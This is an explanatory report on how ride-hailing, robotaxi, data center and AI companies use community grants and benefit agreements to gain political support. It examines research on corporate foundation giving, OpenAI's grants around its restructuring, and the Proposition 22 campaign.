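# Community benefit partnerships as a political strategy for automation companies

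## What community benefit partnerships are and how they can help a company politically

A community benefit partnership is an arrangement in which a company gives money, services or a formal role to a community group or local government in a place where it operates or wants to operate. A charity, advocacy group or association that receives these benefits is called a partner organisation. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber, driverless taxi (robotaxi) companies such as Waymo, and developers of AI data centers enter into such partnerships. These companies also need permission from a council, legislature or safety agency to do business, so a gift to a disability charity or an offer to build a school can have political effects, whether or not the company intends them.

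The simplest form is a grant or gift. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes data center developers who court towns with cash and amenities such as an animal shelter or a lazy river. A company can also bring groups into a public coalition. Organisations on Waymo's *Community Partners* page say they share the belief that autonomous vehicles "can save lives, improve independence, and create new ...". The page also describes the Waymo Accessibility Network, a programme that links the company with disability organisations. Companies and public agencies can work together on a subsidised service, in which the agency may pay the company. In 2016 the transit agency of Pinellas County, Florida, began paying part of the fare for Uber rides to and from its bus stops.

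The most formal kind is the community benefits agreement, a signed contract in which a developer promises a community or local government specified benefits, usually in return for approval or support. *Powering Progress*, a World Resources Institute guide, distinguishes private agreements, between a developer and a coalition of residents, unions and local groups, from public ones, between a developer and a local government that can withhold a rezoning or a utility connection. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has a public agreement that commits three data center developers to $20 million for sustainability and local economic projects, 100% clean energy, and a cap of 20,000 gallons of city water a day at each campus. A company can also make a voluntary pledge, which it may well keep, but no outside party can enforce it as a contract.

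### Three routes to influence

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) describes how political scientists usually sort business power into two types: instrumental power, which comes from lobbyists, donations and expertise, and structural power, which comes from officials' fear that a company will invest elsewhere. A partnership can add to both, but it also works in ways that neither type captures well.

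One way these partnerships help a company politically is by giving officials something to take credit for. In Maryland, developers offered residents a $110 million package that included a $30 million elementary school and a water reclamation system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*. A council member who votes for such a project can point to the school at the next election. The drawbacks (noise, water use, pressure on electricity rates) are less visible and are spread over more people and more years. The company can therefore appeal to officials without asking for a favour, and residents may still be better off overall.

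Partner organisations can also speak to regulators in their own name. When a robotaxi company tells a state agency that its cars will help blind passengers, the agency discounts the statement because the company stands to profit. The same statement from an organisation of blind people carries more weight, as it should if the organisation reached its view independently. Officials often can't tell whether it did, because a company and a nonprofit may both submit comments on the same proposed regulation (co-commenting), and the nonprofit's letter need not mention a grant from the company. Economists have used the giving records of corporate foundations to measure how often donations and co-commenting occur together.

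Uber's dealings with labour groups show how hard it is to tell from a payment whether a company has influenced the group it paid. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work*, a working paper by Collier, Dubal and Carter (2017), describes two cases. The Freelancers Union, which speaks for independent contractors, became a paid consultant to Uber and in 2016 agreed to design portable benefits for drivers. The Machinists' union created an Independent Drivers Guild in New York. Uber agreed to set up grievance procedures and discuss benefits, and the guild agreed not to challenge the drivers' status as independent contractors, on which much of Uber's cost advantage depended. The guild gave up a position it might otherwise have taken, but the Freelancers Union probably gave up nothing, because it had championed contractor status long before Uber hired it. A company can pick partners who already agree with it,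 and its money then gives them more means to speak without changing anyone's opinion.

A company's opponents also have interests. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance argued that Uber drivers were employees, a status it had never sought for taxi drivers. Collier and her co-authors attribute this argument to the alliance's wish to protect taxi drivers from competition.

Scholars of ride-hailing have paid most attention to the third route, which runs through a company's users. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) follows Uber through American cities, state legislatures and courts. Riders and drivers had a stake in the rules but were too dispersed to wield power themselves, so others, often Uber, acted for them, which the paper calls surrogate representation. Uber mobilised large numbers of riders and drivers to lobby for rules it was willing to operate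 under, and it largely succeeded. The paper calls this outcome "challenger capture" because the regulator was swayed by a newcomer rather than by an established industry, as in ordinary regulatory capture. Uber first disregarded the taxi rules and then obtained a separate set of rules for itself.

Uber put a message in its app, and a driver or rider could sign it with one click. Scattered groups usually stay quiet because organising takes each member more effort than it is worth, and the app solved that problem. It also meant that Uber wrote the message. Drivers generally did want the company to keep offering flexible work, so their support was real, but the 2017 working paper found that Uber did not mobilise them over their own labour grievances. It concludes that the drivers' interests reached regulators in a biased form. Some episodes look worse. Edelman, a critic of Uber, recalls in *Teen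 Safety, Uber’s Protests, and the Democratic Process* that in 2015 the company delivered eight boxes of supposed user petitions to regulators in St. Louis, and that the boxes held only water bottles.

Culpepper and Thelen offer a more general theory of what they call platform power. Companies have this power when they operate at a large economic scale and provide the terms on which many consumers get goods, services and information. It depends on those consumers' tacit allegiance, which makes politicians hesitate to regulate a service that constituents use every day. The theory predicts that this protection will fail when users' interests conflict with the company's on an issue, or when people start to think about the issue as citizens rather than as consumers.

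Culpepper and Thelen use Denmark as their example of the citizen's view winning. Unions there used comic videos to shift the argument about Uber to tax evasion and the welfare state, and the videos drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. India shows that a free service does not always win goodwill. Facebook offered Indians Free Basics, a free, limited set of internet services, spent $45 million on publicity, and urged users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator objected to the company's "self-appointed spokesmanship" for its users and ruled against the scheme in February 2016. Culpepper and Thelen chose these cases to illustrate a concept, so their article does not measure how often platform power wins.

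The theory also helps explain why a company new to a city would want local partners. A company's users can help it politically only if they vote in the place that makes the decision. Uber's riders mostly did, but Airbnb's guests lived elsewhere, and New York, San Francisco, Berlin and other cities put limits on it. A robotaxi company applying for its first permit has no local riders. A disability group or a cycling club has members who vote there, and can provide political support until the company has riders. Culpepper and Thelen don't draw this conclusion themselves, but it follows fairly directly from their argument.

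### Who decides, and how the law treats the money

Which voters matter depends on which government decides, and in the United States that is often unclear. Traditionally the federal government oversees vehicle safety standards, states issue driver's licences and local governments regulate road use. Driverless cars blur this division because the vehicle is also the driver. As of July 2026 Congress had passed no law to clarify it, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). Governors, legislators, mayors and counties have jointly asked Congress to let them keep regulating the safe operation of vehicles, in the National Governors Association's *State, Territory, and Local Governments Urge Congress to Preserve Roadway Authority*. Data centers depend far more on local land-use decisions, and sometimes on voters directly. In June 2026 residents of Monterey Park, California,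 voted to ban them, and only another ballot measure can undo the ban, GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation’s First to Ban Data Centers* (2026) reported.

A state can take such decisions away from its cities through preemption, which means passing a law that stops cities from making their own rules on a subject. In an unusually clear example, the South Dakota Legislature's *Controlling authority* (2024) bars any political subdivision from prohibiting fully autonomous vehicles or imposing taxes, fees or other requirements specific to them. Ride-hailing companies turned to state law earlier. According to the working paper, 34 states had passed laws on Uber and similar companies by August 2016, though not all of those laws preempted cities. Ohio's 2015 law did preempt them and put a state commission in charge. It did not require wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which people can enter and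 ride in without leaving their wheelchairs. Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These*, written from an advocate's standpoint, also blames laws of this type for the loss of accessible taxis.

State preemption can also limit the partnerships themselves. WRI notes that Texas prevents local governments from requiring or enforcing community benefits agreements, and Tennessee forbids them to make an agreement a condition of state incentives or tax breaks. The federal government may in turn preempt state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still fighting federal efforts to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends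 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A partnership's value to a company depends partly on whether the city or the state controls the permit. Thelen told Good Authority, a political science site, that the number of American jurisdictions lets companies "play the system". A city that controls the permit can bargain for benefits, but it has little to bargain with if the state has preempted its authority. A company that still gives money there may want goodwill, future riders, or local witnesses for a hearing in the state capital.

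A company can deduct gifts to charities that qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, up to 10 percent of its taxable income. Since 2026, it can deduct only the part of its giving that exceeds 1 percent of that income. It cannot deduct spending on political campaigns or on lobbying legislatures, which since the end of 2017 has included lobbying city councils. Federal law also forbids it to give directly to federal candidates, though it may spend without limit on independent advertising and ballot measures.

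The charity itself may not support or oppose any candidate, and lobbying on legislation may not be a substantial part of its work. Many charities choose a fixed formula instead of that vague test. It lets them spend up to 20 percent of their first $500,000 on lobbying and smaller shares of anything above that, with a limit of $1 million a year. A comment to an agency on a proposed regulation generally doesn't count as lobbying under these rules, so a company can deduct a gift to a charity that lawfully files a comment supporting the company's position a month later. A corporate foundation must list its grants in a public tax return, but a company that gives directly usually doesn't have to disclose its gifts publicly.

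### Three readings of the same arrangement

On the most favourable reading, a partnership is a trade that benefits both sides. The company gets the permission it wants, and the agreement compensates neighbours for noise and traffic. *Community Benefits Agreements Can Build Trust in Data Center Projects* (Malito, Ronda and Forman, 2026) makes this case from the perspective of lawyers who often hear people in the industry talk about trust and transparency. *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*, from Columbia Law School's Sabin Center, points out that a city can secure enforceable promises on local hiring, wages and the right to unionise. A partner organisation can add that it would rather influence a vehicle's design while the design can still change than complain afterwards. The company doesn't have to be generous, but the partnership must provide additionality, meaning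 that some of the benefit would not have existed without it.

Critics say the company is buying legitimacy by paying for the appearance of local consent, at a price that is small compared with the value of a favourable rule. They don't have to allege bribery, only that company money determines which groups can afford to turn up. Culpepper and Thelen describe a consumer advocate in Brussels who complained that officials treated Airbnb as the voice of consumers when it represented only its own business. This criticism runs into the Freelancers Union problem. The company may have funded a group that already agreed with it, so critics need evidence of what the group thought before it was paid.

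Other observers like the idea of these agreements but distrust the contracts. Howell's *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean for McLean* (2026), on McLean County, Illinois, found that some people praised agreements as a way to build trust and others called them empty promises. WRI quotes weak clauses in which developers merely "strive to hire 30% of workers locally", and warns that a developer may sign through a shell company that it can later dissolve. Even Lancaster's agreement leaves much of its substance to plans that the developers will submit later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026). In August, the Federation could find no other executed data center agreement posted publicly. Stronger terms do exist, such as in St. Louis, where a data center developer must pay the city $15,000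 for every $100,000 by which local tax revenue falls short of the projection.

The doubts about weak terms and the doubts about bought support meet at an awkward point of contract law. A court will enforce a contract only if each side gave something up. What community groups typically give, Make Justice Normal's *Enforceability of Community Benefits Agreements* explains, is a promise not to sue to stop the project. The concession that makes a private agreement binding can thus be the same one that takes an opponent out of the fight, and a single agreement may fit all three readings at once. To judge a particular partnership, an official, journalist or board member can ask six questions:

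1. Did the support arrive close to a vote, permit or rulemaking that mattered to the company?
2. Did the partner organisation's public position change after the support began?
3. Who actually receives the benefit, and how much of it would have existed anyway?
4. Can anyone outside the company enforce the promise, and at what cost to the company if it fails?
5. Do the people speaking in favour represent those who will live with the decision?
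6. Did the regulation change, and is there good reason to credit the partnership for it?

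## Does the giving follow the political calendar?

The simplest way to check the timing of a company's gifts is to put them on one calendar with the permit applications, comment deadlines, hearings, votes and appeals for the decisions it needs. Each gift needs more than one date, because a company may promise money in spring, choose the recipients in summer and pay them in winter. The promise can matter politically long before the payment. A corporate foundation's tax return covers a whole year, so the exact dates usually have to come from press releases, board minutes or the recipients.

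A gift made close to a government decision is weaker evidence of political timing than it seems. Suppose a company faces four decisions a year in one state, and a reporter counts any gift within 30 days of a decision as suspicious. Four windows of about 60 days cover some 240 days, so about two-thirds of the gifts would match even if the company picked its dates at random. Gifts and decisions can also coincide because a company that is new to a city will apply for permits and look for local partners in the same few months.

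Researchers can test this by comparing a company's giving around political decisions with its giving at times and in places where it needed no political support. If a robotaxi company gives to disability groups only in cities with a vote coming up, and stops once it has its permit, generosity is a poor explanation. If it gives steadily, including in cities that have no say over it, the date of any one gift is weak evidence of a political motive. Researchers should also set the time window around each decision before looking at the gifts, since it's tempting to extend it from 30 days to 45 to include a striking example.

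### What the tax records of corporate foundations show

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) makes this kind of comparison for the charitable foundations of 324 large American companies between 1998 and 2014. The foundations' tax returns list the recipient of every grant above about $4,000, and the economists used the recipients' addresses to match them to congressional districts. The average foundation gave nearly $6 million a year to about 125 organisations.

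They also measured how much each member of the House of Representatives mattered to each company at a given time. Companies must disclose the issues on which they lobby Congress, and each issue falls under one or more committees. For every pairing of an issue and a committee, the measure adds one point if the issue is at the top of the company's lobbying list, the committee oversees it, and the representative sits on that committee. The score changes when a representative joins or leaves a committee or when the company's lobbying priorities shift, and these changes have little to do with what local charities need.

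One of the paper's examples is Joe Baca, a California congressman with a charity named after him in his district. In 2010 the Walmart Foundation gave the charity $6,000. At the time, Baca sat on the Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over credit card fees.

Scores and gifts could be correlated even if foundations had no political motive. Bank of America has ordinary reasons to give to New York charities because it has many employees there, and New York's representatives may seek seats on the Financial Services Committee because finance is a local industry. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compare a foundation's giving in a district with its giving there at other times. They also control for changes that affected the whole district or the foundation's whole budget.

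With all these controls, a 10 percent rise in the score was associated with a rise of about 0.4 percent in charitable giving to the district and about 6 percent in donations from the company's political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects money from employees and shareholders and gives it to candidates. In a comparison with fewer controls, the link with charitable giving was clearest for education and human services, and weak or absent for health, the environment and the arts. That fits the idea that politicians want local projects they can take credit for, though the economists are cautious about ranking charities by their appeal to voters.

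If companies give to a district's charities partly to please its representative, their giving should fall when that representative is about to leave. House members typically leave because of retirement, death or scandal, and a newcomer with little seniority takes over. Charitable giving fell in the departing member's last two-year term and recovered as the successor gained rank. PAC donations followed the same pattern but fell about six times as steeply. This test has fewer controls than the committee comparison, so it can't rule out that something else changed in those districts at the same time.

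Members of Congress must disclose positions such as seats on charity boards, and the economists found 1,087 nonprofits tied to 451 members in this way. In their introduction, they write that a nonprofit is more than four times more likely to get a grant from a corporate foundation if a politician sits on its board, after adjusting for its state, size and sector. The table behind this finding instead shows how many of the foundations gave to each nonprofit. On average, 0.08 foundations gave to a nonprofit without a tie and 5.15 to one with a tie, and the gap was still 4.6 foundations after the adjustments.

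Bertrand and colleagues call that comparison only suggestive. A well-known charity may attract both politicians and donors. In a stricter test that follows the same foundation and the same nonprofit over time, they still find an effect, but it is much smaller than "four times likelier" suggests. When the nonprofit's political contacts covered one more issue that the company lobbied on, the chance of a grant in a given year rose by about 3.5 percent of its usual level, which was below half a percent.

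### How much corporate giving is political

Bertrand and colleagues use the committee results to estimate what share of corporate charity is political. Call the politically motivated part C and the rest N. Tax records reveal only the total, C + N. Suppose that N doesn't respond to committee seats at all, and that C responds exactly as strongly as PAC donations do. The response of PAC donations, measured as an elasticity (the percentage change in giving for each 1 percent change in the score), was 0.637. If all charity were political, its elasticity would also be 0.637, and if none were, it would be zero. The actual figure was 0.040, so:

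C / (C + N) = 0.040 / 0.637 = 0.063, or 6.3 percent

American companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, and 6.3 percent of that is about $1.13 billion. This is about 2.5 times that year's PAC contributions and 35 percent of what all interests spent on federal lobbying. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share is 2.7 to 10.4 percent, or about $0.5 billion to $1.9 billion. With looser controls, the two elasticities are 0.089 and 0.559, and the share rises to 15.9 percent.

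The estimate depends heavily on the assumption, which the economists call very strong, that a committee seat raises the value of political charity and of PAC money in the same proportion. If a seat raises the value of PAC money twice as much as that of political charity, PAC donations will respond more sharply, and the simple division will miss half of the political charity. The share would then double from 6.3 percent to 12.6 percent, or about $2.3 billion. If a seat raises the value of political charity more than that of PAC money, the share falls below 6.3 percent. The calculation also treats every PAC dollar as political. If only half were, the share would halve.

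The dollar figure also assumes that the 6.3 percent share applies to companies' direct gifts, which the study has no data on. Foundations gave only about $5.5 billion of the 2014 total, and companies gave the rest directly. Applied to foundations alone, 6.3 percent comes to about $350 million, which is less than the PAC contributions rather than 2.5 times as much. Bertrand and colleagues argue that a company with something to hide would prefer undisclosed direct gifts, which would make their estimate too low. That is plausible, but nobody has the records to check it.

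On the central estimate, about 94 percent of corporate giving has no connection with committee seats in Congress. Some of it may still be political, because the method can't detect a gift timed to a city council vote or meant to improve a company's general reputation. Much of the rest presumably reflects employees' wishes, marketing or generosity. The study doesn't measure whether companies got anything in return. It gives a reporter good reason to ask about a grant that arrives just before a vote, but an average over hundreds of foundations can't show why a company made that grant.

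### OpenAI's grants and its restructuring

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a useful case because so many of the dates are public. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and later built a commercial business under the nonprofit's control. When it set out to restructure that business, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The main dates are:

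- 29 January 2025: California foundations and nonprofits ask Attorney General Rob Bonta to act, in the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025). They argue that the plan endangers assets that OpenAI holds in trust for charity.
- 2 April 2025: OpenAI (2025) announces a commission that will advise its board on philanthropy within 90 days and gather views from community leaders, particularly in California.
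- 9 April 2025: The coalition, now with about 60 members, petitions Bonta to take legal action before the restructuring goes any further. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) describes the petition as a formal step that would oblige a response.
- 15 May 2025: OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) rejects the complaint, on the ground that it "advances serious misconceptions" about the organisation's charitable focus.
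- July 2025: OpenAI announces an initial $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits*.
- September 2025: The nonprofit launches the fund with an open call for applications. Its chair, Bret Taylor, writes that the restructuring "would unlock the ability to do much more", as Business Insider (2025) reported.
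- October 2025: Both attorneys general approve the restructuring and attach oversight conditions, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, commits $25 billion to charitable causes but gives no time frame, Fortune (2026) reported.
- December 2025: The foundation awards $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, the first grants from what it calls the People-First AI Fund. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes these grants and a later $9.5 million that completed the original pledge.
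- March 2026: The foundation pledges to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on health research, the effects of AI on jobs, and other causes.
- 1 October 2026: The foundation awards another $50 million, to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

The promises fit the political calendar well. OpenAI announced the fund and opened applications while the attorneys general were still deciding, and Taylor publicly linked further giving to the outcome. OpenAI announced its commission a week before the petition, so the petition can't have prompted it. But the coalition had first written to Bonta two months before the commission was announced, which gave OpenAI reason to expect opposition from California's nonprofits.

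The payments fit the political calendar less well. The foundation paid nothing from the fund until the attorneys general had approved the restructuring, and a year after the approval it gave away another $50 million, mostly to new recipients. A company that only wanted to get past two regulators could have stopped once they approved. But OpenAI still needed goodwill after October 2025. Elon Musk was suing over the restructuring until a jury rejected the case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Critics were still pressing Bonta to revisit the agreement, and one of them mentioned a stock market flotation "on the horizon" in a press release from the Economic Security Project. A company in this position always has some decision coming up, so almost any date for a grant would look politically convenient.

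### A charity that controls a company

The 6.3 percent estimate can't be carried over to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally different from the foundations that Bertrand and colleagues studied. An ordinary corporate foundation depends on a company for its money, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's board controls the company. The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it made about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025 percent of that value.

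This structure makes the grants both easier and harder to defend. A charity is supposed to give money away, so a grant to a food bank needs no political explanation. OpenAI has also argued that by keeping equity and control, the charity can give more as the company succeeds commercially. But the equity also gives the charity a financial interest in whatever helps the company, including favourable regulatory decisions. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a group that signed the petition, told Vox Media that the foundation's leaders are "never going to make a decision that is bad for the company". The attorneys general acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence when they approved the restructuring.

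### Did OpenAI fund its critics?

Sara Herschander reported for Vox Media in March 2026 that several of the first grant recipients belonged to EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of California nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring. She also reported that most recipients had little or no connection to AI. The article includes a disclosure that Vox Media has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

"Several" coalition members could easily have won grants by chance. Nearly 3,000 organisations answered the open call and 208 received grants in the first round, a success rate of about 7 percent. If 40 members had applied and the foundation had treated them like everyone else, about three would have won. If only five had applied and three had won, favouritism would be a serious possibility. The number of members that applied is therefore more informative than the number that won.

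That number may well be small, because many members probably couldn't have applied. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* lists large grantmakers such as the California Endowment and the Omidyar Network among the petitioners, along with a Teamsters council and other labour groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* sets out the fund's 2026 rules, which require applicants to be public charities and most to have annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. Similar rules in 2025 would have excluded the unions and the biggest foundations.

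If OpenAI hoped to quiet the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, it failed. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition later asked Bonta to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras. But individual members can go quiet while a coalition stays vocal, so only the members' own statements before and after their grants could show whether the money had an effect.

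The critics have interests too. Some petitioners are grantmakers and others are groups of a kind that usually depends on grants, so the grantmakers may have funded their fellow petitioners. Nonprofits generally also stood to gain if the state made OpenAI set aside more for charity. These interests don't make the critics' legal argument wrong, but anyone who draws up a timeline of OpenAI's gifts should also draw up one of the grantmakers' gifts to other petitioners, to see whether any arrived shortly before January or April 2025.

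### Telling the explanations apart

OpenAI's strongest defence is that giving more money to community groups does at least part of what its critics asked. Their petition, as quoted in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, accused it of allowing charitable assets to be "diverted for private profit". The foundation also followed a process that looks like ordinary philanthropy. Its commission recommended the fund, any eligible group could apply, and the grants were unrestricted, so a recipient could spend the money on criticising OpenAI. The fund is also a poor way to sell ChatGPT, because the 2026 rules say that an applicant's choice of AI tools will not affect the decision.

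A critic can accept these facts and still suspect a political motive. OpenAI set up the commission that recommended the fund. An open call reaches thousands of groups at once, and those that applied in September were still waiting for an answer when the attorneys general decided in October. Unrestricted money is especially valuable to small nonprofits, which may be reluctant to lose it. The average grant in 2026 was about $307,000, roughly 60 percent of the annual budget of the smallest group normally eligible.

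The restructuring probably influenced when OpenAI announced the fund and how it presented it, given that Taylor mentioned the two together. There is much less evidence that politics influenced which groups received money. Settling that would require the full list of applicants with the reviewers' scores. If coalition members with middling scores won grants while better-scored applicants lost, it would be harder to believe that politics played no part. An easier test needs only the grantees' names and locations. A fund designed to win over California's attorney general would have favoured California groups in 2025 and spread its grants more widely after the restructuring was approved.

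The best evidence of motive would be the foundation's internal records, which would show who first proposed the fund, when, and whether the staff who handled the attorneys general helped choose recipients. The political explanation would be much weaker if the grantmaking staff had drafted the fund before the coalition's first letter in January 2025. If the idea came from the people negotiating with Bonta's office that spring, it would be hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence.

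## Does the money change what partner organisations say?

Company money can affect what a partner organisation says in public in three ways. It can lead a group that opposed the company, or had no view, to come out in its favour. It can give a group that already agreed with the company the staff time to write a letter or attend a hearing. It can also silence a group that would otherwise have objected, which is the hardest effect to notice because the group sends no letter.

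To show that a group changed its position, a reporter needs a dated statement from before the money arrived. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes several such cases. A national association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation it began calling the evidence "unclear". In Cleveland, a church leader raised concerns about a plan by the electricity company FirstEnergy, and congregation members marched against it. In 2016 the church received $100,000 from FirstEnergy's foundation, and the same leader was the first to sign a letter supporting the plan.

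Insider testimony is better evidence of a payment's influence than timing, because a group that changes its position after receiving money may have good reasons, such as new evidence or a concession from the company. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light and sent the state regulator comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. The conference's director later said that "if we wanted the money, we had to" support the utilities.

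If the money amplified a view the group sincerely held, the group's letters from before the grant will already express it. That was true of the Freelancers Union, and it may be true of some disability groups that robotaxi companies now fund. After the grant, such a group should speak more often or more prominently but make much the same argument. A group with its own views will also sometimes disagree with its funder on something the funder cares about.

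Evidence of silence has to come from a gap in a group's record. Save the Children, which had campaigned for soda taxes in several states and cities, received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009 and dropped the campaign in 2010. Charities abandon campaigns for many reasons, so a fair test would check whether similar groups without soda money dropped theirs at the same time. A grant contract that forbids criticism would be direct proof. A company can also discourage criticism by withdrawing money, as Peabody Coal did after the St. Louis branch of the NAACP criticised coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the NAACP, the company explained, "We only give money to our friends".

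### What comments on federal rules show

Cases like these usually come to light because someone leaked a document, sued or went looking for a scandal, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is. *Hall of Mirrors* also contains a statistical study of how common it is. American federal agencies generally have to publish proposed rules, accept public comments and explain in the final rule how they dealt with those comments. The economists matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from the foundations of large companies. Their sample covers 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received at least one of these grants and commented at least once.

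A drug company and a health charity may both comment on health rules even if the company doesn't fund the charity. The economists therefore compare each company-nonprofit pair with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything constant about the pair, such as a shared field or ideology. The two were 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had given to the nonprofit that year or the year before. The increase was 46 percent in a stricter comparison that also accounts for years when either was unusually active.

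The rise is small in absolute terms. In an average year, 0.175 percent of all possible pairs commented on the same rule, and a recent gift added 0.133 percentage points, or about 1.3 pairs per thousand. Without comparing each pair with itself over time, the gap between funded and unfunded pairs is 1.167 points, almost nine times as large. So most of the raw link between money and co-commenting reflects which groups companies choose to fund, and only about a ninth shows up in the timing of the gifts. That ninth may understate the effect of money, because a company that funds the same group every year adds almost nothing to the estimate.

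In the strictest test, gifts made in the year after the comments did not predict co-commenting. This makes it less likely that companies were mainly rewarding organisations that had already supported them.

The economists also measured how similar the comments were, using software that compared the words in each pair and gave more weight to rare ones. After a recent gift, a nonprofit's comment was closer to the company's by 6.1 percent of a standard deviation. This change is small, and it is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level. A separate test found no clear effect of donations on how negative the comments sounded. The economists take this as evidence that grantees weren't using a donor's vocabulary to argue against that donor, but the test also gives no sign that the grantees' tone moved closer to the donor's.

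In one of the economists' examples, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to credit for minorities and people on low incomes. In 2011 both warned that a proposed mortgage rule would shut out some borrowers, though the institute blamed the rule's 20 percent down payment requirement and the bank blamed a different provision. The institute's chief executive, Debra Gore-Mann, told Chicago Booth Review, in *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, that funding had never influenced its advocacy, and that the institute counts it as a success when a bank's comments resemble its recommendations. This is a reasonable reply, because a similarity score doesn't show who influenced whom. The institute's account is much more believable if it was already warning before 2010 that large down payments shut out borrowers. The economists say they aren't alleging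 deliberate deception in this case.

Comparing the same company and nonprofit over time can't remove the effect of something else that changes at the same time as the gift. Suppose a company learns that a rule is coming, finds a nonprofit that already dislikes the idea, and gives it a grant so that it can afford to comment. The data would look the same as if the company had bought the comment. Bertrand and colleagues call the first possibility "comments facilitation" and the second "comments-for-sale", and they describe their evidence as circumstantial. They doubt that companies could so often find a group whose views had just come into line with theirs. One of them, Fisman, goes further in a summary also called *Hall of Mirrors*, arguing that leaked documents more often show a deliberate attempt to change a group's position. But people seldom leak a memo about an innocent grant, so leaks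 are a poor guide to what is typical.

Even a sincere comment can mislead the agency if the company paid for the time it took to write. Officials may assume that the group cared enough about the rule to spend its own money on it, and they don't hear from opposing groups that couldn't afford to comment. The study largely fails to capture silence, because a nonprofit that stops commenting lowers the co-commenting figure. If companies buy much silence, the 76 percent figure understates the influence of their money.

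The study's last test examines the discussion that agencies publish alongside a final rule. The discussion was closer to a company's comment by 16 percent of a standard deviation when one of the company's recent grantees had also commented, relative to other companies that commented on the same rule. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about a third more often. Controlling for the company's lobbying spending did not change these results. The paper concludes that a company whose grantees also comment gets more of the regulator's attention. This is a safer conclusion than the one in Fisman's summary, which describes an effect on the content of regulations, because the paper measured the discussion, and an agency may discuss an argument at length in order to reject it.

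### Proposition 22

The same questions arose in the election over California's Proposition 22. In 2019 the state legislature passed Assembly Bill 5, which treated workers as employees unless a company could show that they were free of its control, did work outside its usual business and had an independent trade. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates responded by sponsoring the measure to keep their drivers as independent contractors. In return they promised drivers at least 120 percent of the minimum wage for time spent on a job, help with health insurance costs, and accident insurance. The measure also overrode local rules on drivers' pay and sick leave and required a seven-eighths vote of the legislature for most amendments.

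By 14 October 2020, the California Secretary of State (2020) had recorded $188.9 million in contributions for the measure and $15.9 million against it, a ratio of about 12 to 1. The opposition's funding was also concentrated, with a committee sponsored by labour organisations raising 98 percent of it.

Civil rights groups took both sides. Capital & Main's *Racial Justice Activists Split Over Proposition 22* lists ten NAACP chapters, the National Asian American Coalition and the California branch of Al Sharpton's National Action Network among the supporters. They argued that app work was open to people who had trouble finding other jobs, and that employee status would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs. Uber had sponsored a Sharpton rally that summer. Color of Change, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch criticised the measure. In Capital & Main's *Proposition 22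 Would Weaken Driver Protections, Hurt Workers of Color* (2020), Ken Jacobs, a labour researcher at Berkeley, said the job-loss estimates wrongly assumed that employees would have to work full time.

The state NAACP also endorsed the measure, and its president, Alice Huffman, appeared in the campaign's advertising. In February 2020 the campaign had begun paying AC Public Affairs, a consulting firm that Huffman ran with her sister, in amounts of $10,000 and $15,000. The payments had reached $95,000 by 9 October, according to CNET's *Uber, Lyft paid nearly $100K to firm of NAACP leader* (2020). The campaign said that Huffman was helping with outreach in communities of colour. The payments appear to have been legal, but they went to Huffman's private business rather than to the NAACP, whose name voters saw.

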